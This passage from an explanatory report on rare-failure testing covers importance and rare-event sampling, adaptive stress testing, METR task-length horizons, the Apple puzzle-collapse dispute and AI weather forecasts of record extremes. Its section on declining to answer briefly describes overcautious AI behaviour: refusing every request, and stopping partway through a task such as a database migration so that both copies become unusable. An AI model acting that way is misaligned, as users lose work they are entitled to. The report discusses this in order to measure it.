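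To check the results, they simulated 50,000 summers directly. The 400 guided runs gave accurate estimates for heat waves as rare as one in 50,000 years, while 400 ordinary runs were accurate only up to about one in 50 years. For heat waves that occur once in 10,000 years, the guided runs were generally about 100 times as efficient. The exception was the precision of the probability estimates for France, where the gain peaked at 25 times and fell to 10 times for the rarest events. Extreme value theory, applied to 400 ordinary runs, gave ranges that included the right answer but were up to four times as wide.

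The emulator was not accurate enough to replace PlaSim. When Lancelin and colleagues used it to simulate all 50,000 summers, it gave wrong frequencies even for heat waves that occur once a decade. It could still rank the runs well enough to guide the search, because a score affects which runs the algorithm copies, and the weights correct for the copying.

Schreck, Chapman and colleagues (2026) ran the whole simulation inside an emulator in *Conditional Tropical Cyclogenesis Rates via Rare-Event Sampling in a Neural Weather Emulator*. They estimated how often Atlantic disturbances would grow into strong tropical storms or hurricanes from 98 starting conditions in the 2022 season. Their staged sampling method used successively lower air pressures at the storm's centre as its levels, from 1,000 to 975 hectopascals. The estimated rates varied almost a thousandfold between starting conditions.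 The method was between 3 and 140 times as efficient as direct sampling, with the largest gains where storms were rarest.

The stages also show where storms usually fail to develop. In the conditions shortly before Hurricane Earl, the main obstacle was the first stage, when a loose disturbance becomes organised. Before Hurricane Ian, it was the last stages of intensification. A car developer could similarly use splitting to learn whether most near misses end because the car brakes in time or because the other driver swerves.

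### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing, which engineers developed in the 2010s for aircraft collision-avoidance systems, searches a simulator for the likeliest path to failure. At each moment, an algorithm chooses the disturbances, such as a sensor error or a pedestrian's next step. It is rewarded for causing a failure and penalized for unlikely disturbances, with each penalty based on the logarithm of the disturbance's probability. Adding these logarithms amounts to multiplying the probabilities, so the likeliest path to failure is the one with the smallest total penalty. The algorithm learns from earlier runs which disturbances bring the system closer to failure.

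The result helps engineers decide which failures to fix first. A crash that requires only a slightly late reading from one sensor is more urgent than one that requires three sensors to fail at once while a pedestrian runs backwards.

The probability of failure can be much higher than the probability of the most likely path to failure, because there may be an enormous number of other paths. Suppose a drone crashes if at least 60 of 100 gusts come from the left, and each gust is equally likely to come from either side. Any particular sequence of gusts, including the most likely path to a crash, has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹. The drone still crashes on 2.8% of flights, because so many sequences contain at least 60 gusts from the left.

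A search that finds no failure is also hard to interpret. The zero-failure bound of 3/n applies to random trials, but a search algorithm chooses each run based on the previous ones. It may have used thousands of runs on variations of one unpromising path.

A tester who wants a probability can use the paths to start importance sampling, choosing a q that draws cases near each known failure. Arief and colleagues build on a related idea, the dominating point, which is roughly the most likely failure in its part of the space of conditions. The tester has to find all the important dominating points, or the estimate will be too low for the same reason as in the low-sun example.

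### The input distribution and the simulator

All these estimates depend on how often the tester assumes each condition occurs. If heavy rain is three times as common as the tester assumes, crashes in heavy rain will be three times as common as estimated. Simulating more trips would narrow the margin of error but wouldn't correct the estimate.

In the experiments on overlong replies, the failure rate could depend heavily on how the random prompts were generated. The prompts came from a mapping based on the vocabulary of a chosen language model, and changing that model changed the kinds of prompts. NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B gave an overlong reply to 54.5% of prompts from one mapping and 0.93% of those from another. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* makes clear that neither figure estimates how often real users would get such a reply. The rates are useful for comparing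 models on the same prompts. With one shared mapping, they ranged from 0.13% to 100% across ten openly available models.

The problem is smaller for a single fixed prompt, because the developer can get the probability of each answer from the model. The developer still needs to know which prompts people will send. Dorman and colleagues suggest estimating the failure probability precisely for a few prompts and then extrapolating to many, as Jones and colleagues do.

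Testing in a simulator adds the assumption that the simulator reproduces whatever causes the failure. If the simulated camera never has glare, low sun will never cause a crash, whatever q the tester chooses. Lancelin and colleagues showed that their method recovers PlaSim's heat-wave frequencies, but they leave open how well PlaSim's rarest heat waves match real ones. Schreck and colleagues compared their staged estimates with a direct count in the same emulator and found an average ratio of 1.03. They point out that this check can't detect an error that affects both estimates equally. For instance, their emulator keeps sea-surface temperature fixed during a run, although storms draw energy from warm water.

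These methods work by causing many failures, so testers often have to use simulators. Schwarzer and Niekum warn that deliberately causing severe failures may be dangerous even during an evaluation. Testers have plenty of records for checking a simulator's behaviour in ordinary conditions, but few real failures for checking it in the rare conditions that matter most.

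## How performance falls when test conditions are made harder

A severity sweep tests a system at increasing severities and records the result at each one. AAA ran a short sweep when it raised the speed of its braking trials from 35 to 45 and then 55 mph. In this section, passing means scoring above the pass mark on a task, except in one dangerous-capability example.

### Designing a sweep

The tester chooses a condition to vary, such as noise or task length, then picks levels below, at and far above the severity of the standard test. The tester runs enough trials at each level to estimate the failure rate and records how much harm each failure did. Plotting failure rate and harm against severity shows where the system starts to fail and whether its failures get worse as conditions get harder. If the failure rate rises sharply between two levels, the tester adds more levels between them.

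Testing at widely spaced severity levels can make a gradual rise in failures look sudden. The steep system in the earlier worked example fails 1% of the time at severity 1 and 87% at severity 2. Extra tests at 1.25, 1.5 and 1.75 would show failure rates of 11%, 38% and 68%. Wide spacing can also miss a problem if a system fails only within a narrow range, as a program might if it mishandles files of one particular size.

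Small samples cause similar errors. Suppose the true failure rate is 20% at one step and 40% at the next, and the tester runs five trials at each. About one sweep in ten will show no failures at the first step and at least three at the second.

An average can hide a severe failure under one condition. If an image classifier loses 5 percentage points of accuracy under each of 14 kinds of distortion and 75 points under a fifteenth, its average loss is less than 10 points. Average performance can also decline smoothly as conditions get harder even when every individual failure is abrupt, because the failures occur at different levels of difficulty.

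### Distorted images

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, an early benchmark for testing image recognition at increasing levels of difficulty. It applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, to photographs from ImageNet, a standard test collection, at five strengths each. Hendrycks and Dietterich compared AlexNet, a network from 2012, with the later and far more accurate ResNet family, and found that corruption lowered accuracy by about as much in both, despite years of progress on the standard test.

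ImageNet-C may exaggerate how badly classifiers would do in use. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes the objection that the benchmark tests classifiers as if they had no prior knowledge of a corruption, even one they have already encountered many times. A camera in fog records thousands of foggy frames, and a system that adapts to them could do better than its benchmark score.

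Random corruption is also much milder than a deliberate attack of the same size. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) cites a proof that a network can withstand random noise and still be vulnerable to attack. To see why, suppose a simplified classifier adds up the 150,528 numbers in a small colour image, each weighted +1 or −1. If noise moves every number up or down by one unit at random, most of the changes cancel, and the total typically moves by about 388, the square root of 150,528. An attacker who chooses the direction of each change so that they all push the total the same way moves it by 150,528. Testers therefore need separate sweeps for noise and for attacks.

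Developers can harden a network by training it on attacked images, with a limit on how far the attack may change each pixel. This training corrects errors only for attacks within that limit. If many images have breaking points just past the limit, the network will do well in a test at that size and fail abruptly at a slightly larger one, so testers should keep increasing the attack size well past the limit. Hardening can also help against changes it was not designed for. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that one defence still gave substantial protection against common perturbations, even though attackers had already learned to bypass it.

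### Equal scores that diverge under stress

Two systems with the same test score can have different failure curves, even if the same developer trained them on the same data with the same method. D'Amour and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, compared predictors that differed only in arbitrary choices, such as the random seed that sets a network's starting values. The predictors did equally well on held-out data from the same source as their training data, but their results diverged in stress tests on conditions that matter in practice.

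If every version of a model gets worse by the same amount, the new conditions may simply be harder. It matters more when some versions hold up and others don't, because the original test didn't distinguish between them and so left the choice to chance. D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification, and found it in four case studies of deep learning. A developer who retrains a model with a new seed can't assume that the old version's results under harder conditions still apply. They also found that making a model behave well under stress doesn't have to reduce its ordinary accuracy.

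Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. Some of their 12 measures compare ordinary accuracy with accuracy after a disturbance, such as a tool that times out, a reordered data field or a reworded instruction. The score is accuracy after the disturbance divided by ordinary accuracy, with a maximum of 1. An agent that falls from 80% to 60% scores 0.75, and so does one that falls from 40% to 30%. Because each score summarises one level of disturbance, it can't show whether an agent's accuracy would fall sharply if tools timed out twice as often.

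### Task length as a scale of severity

The best-known sweep of AI agents uses task length, measured by how long a skilled person takes. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks and records their times. Each model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

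ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the probability that the model succeeds at a task that takes a person time t, and 1 − p is the probability that it fails. A higher α means a more capable model, and a higher β means that p falls more steeply as t increases. The 80% horizon is the task length t at which p = 0.8.

The first two columns of figures below come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which took them from METR's data. The last column extends each model's curve to a 99% success rate.

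| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 99% horizon, by extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 46 seconds |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 81 seconds |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 19 seconds |

Opus 4.6 has twice the 50% horizon of GPT-5.2 but almost the same 80% horizon, and it ranks last in the extrapolation to 99%. A buyer who needs near-perfect reliability could therefore choose the wrong model by looking at the 50% horizon.

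The last column is too uncertain to rank the models. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Small changes in the fitted curve also change the 99% estimate a lot. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, gives horizons of 59 and 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which imply a 99% horizon of 38 seconds. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), METR reported about 55 and 20 minutes for the same model in March 2026, the month it corrected a mistake in its fitting. Those figures imply a 99% horizon of almost two minutes.

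The models' curves may all be equally steep. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks. A formula with one slope (β) for all models predicted unseen results better than METR's separate slopes on 11 of 12 measures. If the slopes are equal, a model's 50% horizon determines the rest of its curve, which was not true of the steep and gradual systems. But the shared slope may predict better only because the available data are too sparse to measure real differences between models.

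Nguyen and Fithian also found that difficulty does not rise steadily with the logarithm of human time. When they replaced the straight-line relationship between the two with a flexible curve, difficulty was almost constant between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller advance for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although each is a tenfold increase. A test that varied task length only between 2 and 30 minutes would make almost any model look robust.

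### What a 50% success rate consists of

At its 50% horizon, a model succeeds consistently on some tasks and fails consistently on others, rather than having an even chance on each. METR looked at GPT-5, whose horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks lasting 90 minutes to 3 hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Across all the models, Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated attempts at the same task all ended the same way 83% of the time, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent.

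Retries are therefore less useful than one would expect from the average. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, at least one of three would succeed 87.5% of the time. For GPT-5's mixture, the figure is 62.5% if the middle third succeed half the time. A model's average performance can also decline gradually while it fails abruptly on particular kinds of task. Users can avoid those tasks once they learn which ones they are.

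Ord considers a simpler explanation of the curve, in which an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a person. The success rate would then halve with each fixed increase in task length, and the 50% horizon would always be 3.1 times the 80% horizon. The two sets of figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet give ratios fairly close to this, 3.9 and 2.75. For the newer models in the table, the ratio ranges from 5.4 to 10.3, possibly because some tasks are beyond a model however short they are, while others are easy at any length. Both horizons are uncertain enough that the true ratios could be smaller.

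### Running out of hard tasks

A sweep has to include conditions severe enough to make the system fail, and METR's tasks no longer do so reliably for the strongest models. METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 to 228 tasks and more than doubled the number that take at least eight hours, but only to 31. People had completed just five of those, so the times for the other 26 are estimates. Some models' estimated time horizons changed substantially under the new set-up, mainly because of the changed tasks and random variation between runs, and to a lesser extent because METR also switched testing software. The estimate fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5.

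For Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 to 61 hours. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), METR's Joel Becker says that adding or removing a single task might have changed an estimate of 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. METR now marks any estimate above 16 hours as unreliable. Longer tasks would help, but at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, timing one person on one 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. The problem persisted into November 2026, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) described those capabilities as increasingly hard to measure.

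The missing upper limit is most serious in a dangerous-capability test, where a model passes by staying below the pass mark. If a developer required stronger safeguards for any model with a horizon above 40 hours, it could not tell from the interval for Opus 4.6 whether that model had passed.

### Task length in real work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update of November 2026 estimates how often its own agents complete the tasks its researchers give them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks that would take four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The October odds of success were 37% lower for the longer tasks than for the shorter ones. In METR's tests, the odds for the three models in the table fall by between 34% and 44% each time task length doubles. Success therefore declines about as gradually in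 real work as in the benchmark, at least over this one doubling.

AI agents succeed much less often in real work than in tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates that the 80% horizon, the length of task in human working time at which agents succeed 80% of the time, is about 9 minutes for agents at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. On METR's tasks, Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was about four hours. Part of the gap comes from how task length is measured, because METR times people who are new to a project, and someone who knows the project may finish the same work several times faster. Researchers also sometimes give agents ambiguous or impossible requests. Naam raised the OpenAI figure to allow for this, but the size of that adjustment is a judgment call.

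Tasks also differ in difficulty for reasons other than length. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, September 2026) reports that people intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months before its publication. A failure curve that counts those successes therefore understates how often agents would fail if they worked alone.

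### A collapse on harder puzzles

In June 2025, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* what looked like an abrupt failure in models that write out their reasoning before answering. They used four puzzles whose difficulty they could raise one step at a time. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the model moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, with DeepSeek-V3. The versions without extended reasoning did better on easy puzzles, and the reasoning versions did better on moderately hard ones. All of them failed on the hardest puzzles, however much computing power they had for their answers.

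Performance drops abruptly partly because difficulty is measured in discs. A Tower of Hanoi puzzle with n discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disc roughly doubles the work. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) derives the number of moves for other puzzles and combines it with a model of compounding errors. In the simplest such model, every move has the same chance of being right, and one mistake ruins the solution.

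| Discs | Moves | Solved if 99.9% of moves are right | Solved if 99% of moves are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 88% | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 0.003% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% | practically never |

Success falls sharply between 8 and 12 discs, although the error rate per move stays the same. In the blocks puzzle, the number of moves grows only in proportion to the number of blocks, so the same error rate would produce a much more gradual decline.

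In practice, a model's error rate isn't always constant from one turn to the next. *The Ineliminable Anchor* describes experiments in which earlier mistakes made later ones more likely in models without extended reasoning. When Alibaba's Qwen3 used extended reasoning in these experiments, its accuracy stayed relatively stable up to the hundredth turn. Telling models to reconsider doesn't reliably help, since it can make them change correct answers.

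Critics of the Apple study blamed the test, in part because a full list of moves for a tall tower may exceed a model's maximum answer length. If each move takes ten tokens, a limit of 30,000 tokens leaves room to solve 11 discs but not 12. A model that made no mistakes would then fail at 12 discs because its answer would be cut off partway through the list.

*Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) tested models on the Tower of Hanoi with a 30,000-token limit. No answer was cut off, so the limit was not the main obstacle in that experiment. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that models used far fewer tokens once the puzzle was too hard for them. If they had been running out of tokens, they would have used nearly all of them. The drop could mean that the models ended their attempts early, a change in behaviour that compounding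 errors can't explain.

The other objection was correct. In the river-crossing puzzle, pairs of people must cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* points out that some of the starting positions had no solution. For example, no more than five pairs can cross in a boat that holds three people. Even a perfect solver would therefore score zero on six pairs, and a model that replied "impossible" would deserve credit.

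The dispute suggests several checks when performance suddenly collapses. An exhaustive search program can confirm that every item has a solution. Answers that all stop at a similar length suggest an output limit. If the answers are complete but contain one wrong move, a small chance of error at each move may have added up over a long solution. Asking for a short program that solves the puzzle can show whether the model can produce a general method, since a few lines of code will solve a tower of any height. A model that can write the program but can't list the moves still has a weakness if its job requires carrying out a thousand steps without a program.

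Flawed questions can also distort the easy end of a curve. According to Lee, about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, contain errors, so even a model that always answers correctly can't score much above 93%. A tester who didn't know this might conclude that every model has a small, persistent failure rate on easy questions.

The models in the Apple study are now old. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* covers a 2026 OpenAI model that had to answer without writing out its reasoning. The model did far better than earlier ones on every puzzle in a different collection, and on other tasks that require many sequential steps. Its 50% horizon was probably between 15 and 40 minutes, and it came close to exhausting the collection. The same team, using data up to April 2026, had predicted only that such horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028. The collapse in 2025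 therefore reflected the limits of the models tested, and newer models have higher limits.

### Declining to answer

A falling success rate doesn't show whether a system is becoming dangerous. A model that replies "I don't know", or an agent that stops and asks for help, has failed the task but may have ended in a safe state. Evaluators should therefore count correct results, wrong results and abstentions separately at each level of difficulty.

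A test of accuracy alone would give the same score to two medical assistants that each answer 40 of 100 hard questions correctly, even if one causes much more harm. Suppose the first gives wrong answers to the other 60, while the second gives 5 wrong answers and refers 55 questions to a doctor. If a wrong answer causes 10 units of harm and a referral causes 1, the first assistant causes 600 units and the second 105.

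The costs also determine when a system should abstain. If a wrong answer costs L, an abstention costs A, and the system is right with probability p, answering is better only if (1 − p) × L is less than A, or

p > 1 − A/L

With the costs above, the assistant should answer only when it is more than 90% sure. This works only if its confidence is accurate, and confidence may be least accurate in hard conditions. Rabanser and colleagues measure both calibration (for example, whether tasks given 80% confidence succeed 80% of the time) and discrimination (whether successes get higher confidence than failures). Repeating both measurements at each severity would show whether a system's confidence is still reliable enough to decide when it should answer.

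OpenAI reported separate figures for how often its 2025 models o3 and o4-mini answered factual questions correctly and how often they made things up. A model can lower the second figure by declining to guess.

METR's curves contain less information about harm. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* notes METR's own admission that very few of its tasks penalize a single mistake. Submitting unfinished code and deleting a database would look like the same failure on the curve. Rabanser and colleagues score rule violations separately, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for low, medium and high severity, and leave them out of their overall reliability score so that good averages can't hide rare disasters. But their safety score, like the expected-harm formula, multiplies frequency by severity, so an agent that commits a severe violation in 1% of tasks gets the same 0.99 as one that commits a minor violation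 in 4%.

A system can abstain too much. One that refuses every request never gives a wrong answer, so a limit on wrong answers needs to be paired with a minimum rate of useful ones. Abstaining partway through a task can also do damage. An agent that stops halfway through moving a company's records to a new database may leave both copies unusable, whereas asking for help before starting would do no damage.

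## AI weather forecasts of record-breaking events

In a severity sweep, testers have to create harsh conditions, but extreme weather occurs every year, when some places break their records for heat, cold or wind. AI models now forecast ordinary weather better than the leading physics-based models, so record-breaking weather is a natural test of whether a good average score predicts accuracy in extreme conditions. In this section, an AI model passes if it forecasts these events more accurately than the physics-based models do.

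Physics-based models forecast the weather by solving equations of motion and heat. AI models learn from past weather, mostly ERA5, a global reconstruction that combines decades of observations with a physics-based model. The usual benchmark is HRES, a high-resolution forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026) report in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* that Google's GraphCast beat HRES on 90% of 1,380 measures.

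### Errors on broken records

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, collected the local records that fell in 2018 and 2020. They divided the world's land, except Antarctica, into 244,450 grid cells. The record for each cell and calendar month was the most extreme value in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017, the training period for most of the AI models. In 2020, heat broke these records 162,751 times, cold 32,991 times and wind 53,345 times. One heatwave can break records in many neighbouring cells, so there were far fewer separate events. Heat records made up only about one in 1,100 of the year's cases, too few to affect an average score much.

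Across all weather in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi forecast temperature better than HRES at most lead times (how far in advance a forecast is made), and GraphCast, FuXi and Pangu-Weather all forecast wind better. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors than all three at nearly every lead time. The gap was widest at short lead times and narrowed beyond five days.

The AI models' errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the record, without jumping suddenly at the old record. Their forecasts were too cool for heat records and too warm for cold ones. HRES's error on cold records was nearly constant, and it underestimated heat and wind records only mildly. The AI models also forecast too few records and tended to make errors on the same events, so combining them would help less than combining forecasts with independent errors.

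Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models have a structural problem with extrapolation, meaning they can't properly forecast values beyond the range of their training data. They say the forecasts behave as if they had a soft cap near the old record.

### Why a good average forecast understates extremes

The AI models in this comparison each give a single forecast, and developers typically train such models to minimise average squared error. The forecast that minimises this error is the mean of the possible outcomes, which is rarely extreme.

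Suppose the old record is 35°C, and a weather pattern leads to 32°C with 60% probability, 36°C with 30% and 40°C with 10%. Forecasting the mean, 34°C, gives an average squared error of 7.2, compared with 11.2 for forecasting 32°C and 43.2 for forecasting 40°C. A model that minimizes average squared error will therefore forecast 34°C every time, even if its probabilities are exactly right. It never forecasts a record, although the chance of one is 40%. Its forecast is 2°C too low when the temperature breaks the record by 1°C, and 6°C too low when the temperature breaks it by 5°C.

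Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) prove in *Beyond the record* that, in general, if someone selects only outcomes above a threshold, even a perfect forecast of the mean is too low on average, and raising the threshold can't shrink the shortfall. Errors that grow as the threshold rises therefore don't by themselves show that a model can't extrapolate. The models' forecasts also aren't capped at past records. In a repeat of the 2020 test on a coarser grid, GraphCast forecast 3,888 heat records two days ahead, compared with 7,754 in ERA5.

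HRES is a single run of a physics-based model, so it represents one possible outcome rather than the mean. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* that comparing HRES with an AI model's mean confuses a difference in forecast type with a difference in quality.

This objection explains why the AI models forecast too few records, but not why HRES had smaller errors when records were broken. In the example, a forecaster who picks one of the three temperatures at random, using the correct probabilities, predicts records as often as they occur. But on days that reach 40°C, this forecaster's average forecast is still 34°C, and the typical (root-mean-square) error is 6.6 degrees, compared with 6 for always forecasting the mean. HRES must have had some other advantage, such as better information about record-breaking days,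 a general tendency to forecast more extreme values, or an error measure that favoured it.

### Which version of the weather counts as true

Weather stations don't cover the whole world, so researchers usually check forecasts against a reconstruction of the weather. As is standard, Zhang and colleagues checked most AI models against ERA5, and checked HRES against its own analysis, the estimate of current weather from which each HRES forecast starts. Van Velthoven and colleagues checked both kinds of model against both references. The table shows typical errors in two-day forecasts of the 2020 records found in ERA5.

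| Record | HRES, against ERA5 | GraphCast, against ERA5 | HRES, against HRES analysis | GraphCast, against HRES analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat (°C) | 2.27 | 1.42 | 0.87 | 1.40 |
| Cold (°C) | 2.51 | 2.00 | 1.25 | 1.69 |
| Wind (m/s) | 1.35 | 1.59 | 1.16 | 1.51 |

For heat and cold, GraphCast does better than HRES when both are scored against ERA5, but worse when both are scored against HRES's own analysis. The usual comparison for heat, GraphCast's 1.42 with HRES's 0.87, makes HRES look clearly better. For wind, HRES does better against either reference, so its advantage is harder to attribute to the choice of reference.

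To address part of this problem, Zhang and colleagues also tested operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather against the HRES analysis, and HRES still performed better. This version of GraphCast had been trained further on HRES analyses from 2016 to 2021, which included the test year. Its worse performance is evidence of a real weakness, but not necessarily of a failure to extrapolate, because the records it got wrong were in its training data.

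The two reference datasets often differ on whether a record was broken. Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 cases of record heat in ERA5 for 2022 and 795,818 in the HRES analysis, but only 317,268 appeared in both. Much of the difference is in mountains and along coasts, where the finer grid of the HRES analysis captures local variations that ERA5 smooths out.

### Forecasting the probability of a record

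An ensemble avoids the problem of forecasting the mean by producing many forecasts, each a possible outcome. If 10 of 50 forecasts exceed the old record, the estimated probability of a new record is 20%. Wessel and colleagues compared two of Google's AI ensembles, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, with the European Centre's physics-based ensemble over land in 2022. They also tested a version of the physics-based ensemble with a standard statistical correction fitted to its past errors.

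The main measure was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if a record is broken and 0 if it isn't. The score also covers days without records, so a model can't improve it by always predicting extremes. The table gives the improvement in this score over the uncorrected physics-based ensemble three days ahead, and the share of heat records that were hotter than every ensemble member's forecast at lead times of up to five days.

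| Ensemble | Improvement in Brier score for record heat | Records hotter than every member |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | – | 39–45% |
| Physics-based, corrected | 14% | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% |

During the July 2022 heatwave, for example, every member of the physics-based ensemble underpredicted London's peak temperature on 19 July, both 36 and 12 hours ahead. The AI ensembles, especially WeatherGen, gave substantial probability to temperatures near the actual peak.

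The statistical correction removed most of the physics-based ensemble's misses, so forecasters can fix much of its error without AI. But records occurred only 72% as often as the corrected ensemble predicted, compared with 97% for WeatherNext 2. The AI ensembles also had better Brier scores for records than the corrected ensemble.

Wessel and colleagues checked the result against 5,778 weather stations. For record heat, WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score by 10% at three days and 19% at three and a half days, and WeatherGen by 7% and 16%. Against ERA5, the results were mixed, and the physics-based ensemble did better on records three days ahead. An earlier AI ensemble trained only on ERA5 showed the opposite pattern in 2020, clearly beating the physics-based ensemble when scored against ERA5 but not when scored against the HRES analysis. AI models seem to pick up the biases of the reconstruction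 they are trained on. The station results are therefore the best evidence that the AI ensembles' advantage is real, although both reconstructions also use station data.

Wessel and colleagues' explanation for HRES's earlier success is less convincing. When heat records fell in 2022, HRES was hotter than the physics-based ensemble's mean more than 80% of the time. They attribute this to HRES being a single run that isn't pulled toward the mean, but a typical ensemble member would be above the mean only about half the time. HRES ran on a grid twice as fine as the ensemble's in 2022, and the reference came from the same model, so either could have helped it.

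The study covers one year and one hazard, and the European Centre has since given its ensemble a finer grid. The study also defined records relative to 1979–2017, but WeatherNext 2 was trained on data through 2021, so some of its successful forecasts may not have required extrapolation.

### Far beyond the old record

Van Velthoven and colleagues closed this gap by defining records relative to 1979–2021. They tested four AI ensembles on 2022 weather, up to ten days ahead, and checked the forecasts against ERA5. They scored only the part of each forecast beyond a threshold, then moved the threshold further past the old record.

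In forecasts made two days ahead, the AI ensembles scored 18% to 34% better than the physics-based ensemble when the threshold was the old heat record. They scored 55% to 62% better when the threshold was two standard deviations above the record, based on how much each place's monthly extremes vary from year to year. But only 28 cases passed that higher threshold, and the AI ensembles' advantage came mostly from raising fewer false alarms. The physics-based ensemble forecast such heat about eight times as often as it occurred. In those 28 cases, WeatherNext 2's forecasts were 18% worse than the physics-based ones on a standard score. These results show that AI ensembles can avoid false alarms about extreme heat, but they are little evidence of how well the ensembles predict it when it occurs.

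The evidence on extreme cold is stronger. In the 203 cases beyond the same threshold, all four AI ensembles did better than the physics-based ensemble on the events themselves, and WeatherNext 2's average penalty was about half as large. For wind, ArchesWeatherGen did better than the physics-based ensemble at every threshold and lead time, while WeatherNext 2 and U-Cast lost their advantage for the most extreme winds at longer lead times. GenCast-mini, a small version of an earlier Google model, did worse on wind throughout.

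### Learning extremes from other places

A record-breaking local event isn't necessarily new to a model trained on weather from the whole world. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes extrapolation from translocation, in which a model learns from similar, equally strong events elsewhere.

Their paper describes an experiment that some of the same researchers published in 2025. They trained versions of FourCastNet, an AI weather model, on data without any tropical cyclones of categories 3 to 5, the top three categories. These versions could not forecast category 5 cyclones. But when the researchers removed the strong cyclones from only the Atlantic or only the Pacific, the model could forecast them in both oceans. The experiment is clearer evidence about extrapolation than the record tests, because the researchers controlled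 the training data.

The 2026 paper examines the storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024. Rainfall averaged 60 mm in 12 hours over a box 100 km wide, compared with a maximum of 33 mm in the training data for that area. GraphCast and the European Centre's AI model, AIFS, both forecast more than 50 mm five days ahead. To find out why, Sun and colleagues trained GraphCast further on data in which they had capped the rain from similar storms outside Dubai at 30 mm. Its forecast for Dubai fell to just over 30 mm, although it still predicted the winds and pressure patterns correctly.

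The experiment shows that GraphCast's forecast for Dubai depended on rainfall elsewhere. It is weaker evidence that the model can't extrapolate, because capping the rain removes strong examples and also teaches the model that powerful storms produce only 30 mm. Training from scratch without the strong storms would be a fairer test, but Sun and colleagues considered it too expensive.

GraphCast also underpredicted rainfall well within its training range. For the five heaviest comparable storms from 2020 to 2023, which brought 90 to 100 mm in 12 hours, its five-day forecasts peaked at 30 to 60 mm. Its training data included a similar storm with 126 mm. FuXi forecast only about 25 mm for Dubai five days ahead but 44 mm one day ahead. Since its training data were the same for both forecasts, the rarity of the event can't fully explain the five-day forecast's failure. Sun and colleagues blame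 smoothing, a loss of small-scale detail that gets worse with lead time. Training on squared error encourages smoothing because a model that forecasts intense rain in slightly the wrong place is penalised twice, once where it forecast the rain and once where the rain fell.

AI models do not always fail beyond the range of their training data. A rainfall generator described in *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) produced storms more extreme than any in its training data.

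### Tropical cyclones

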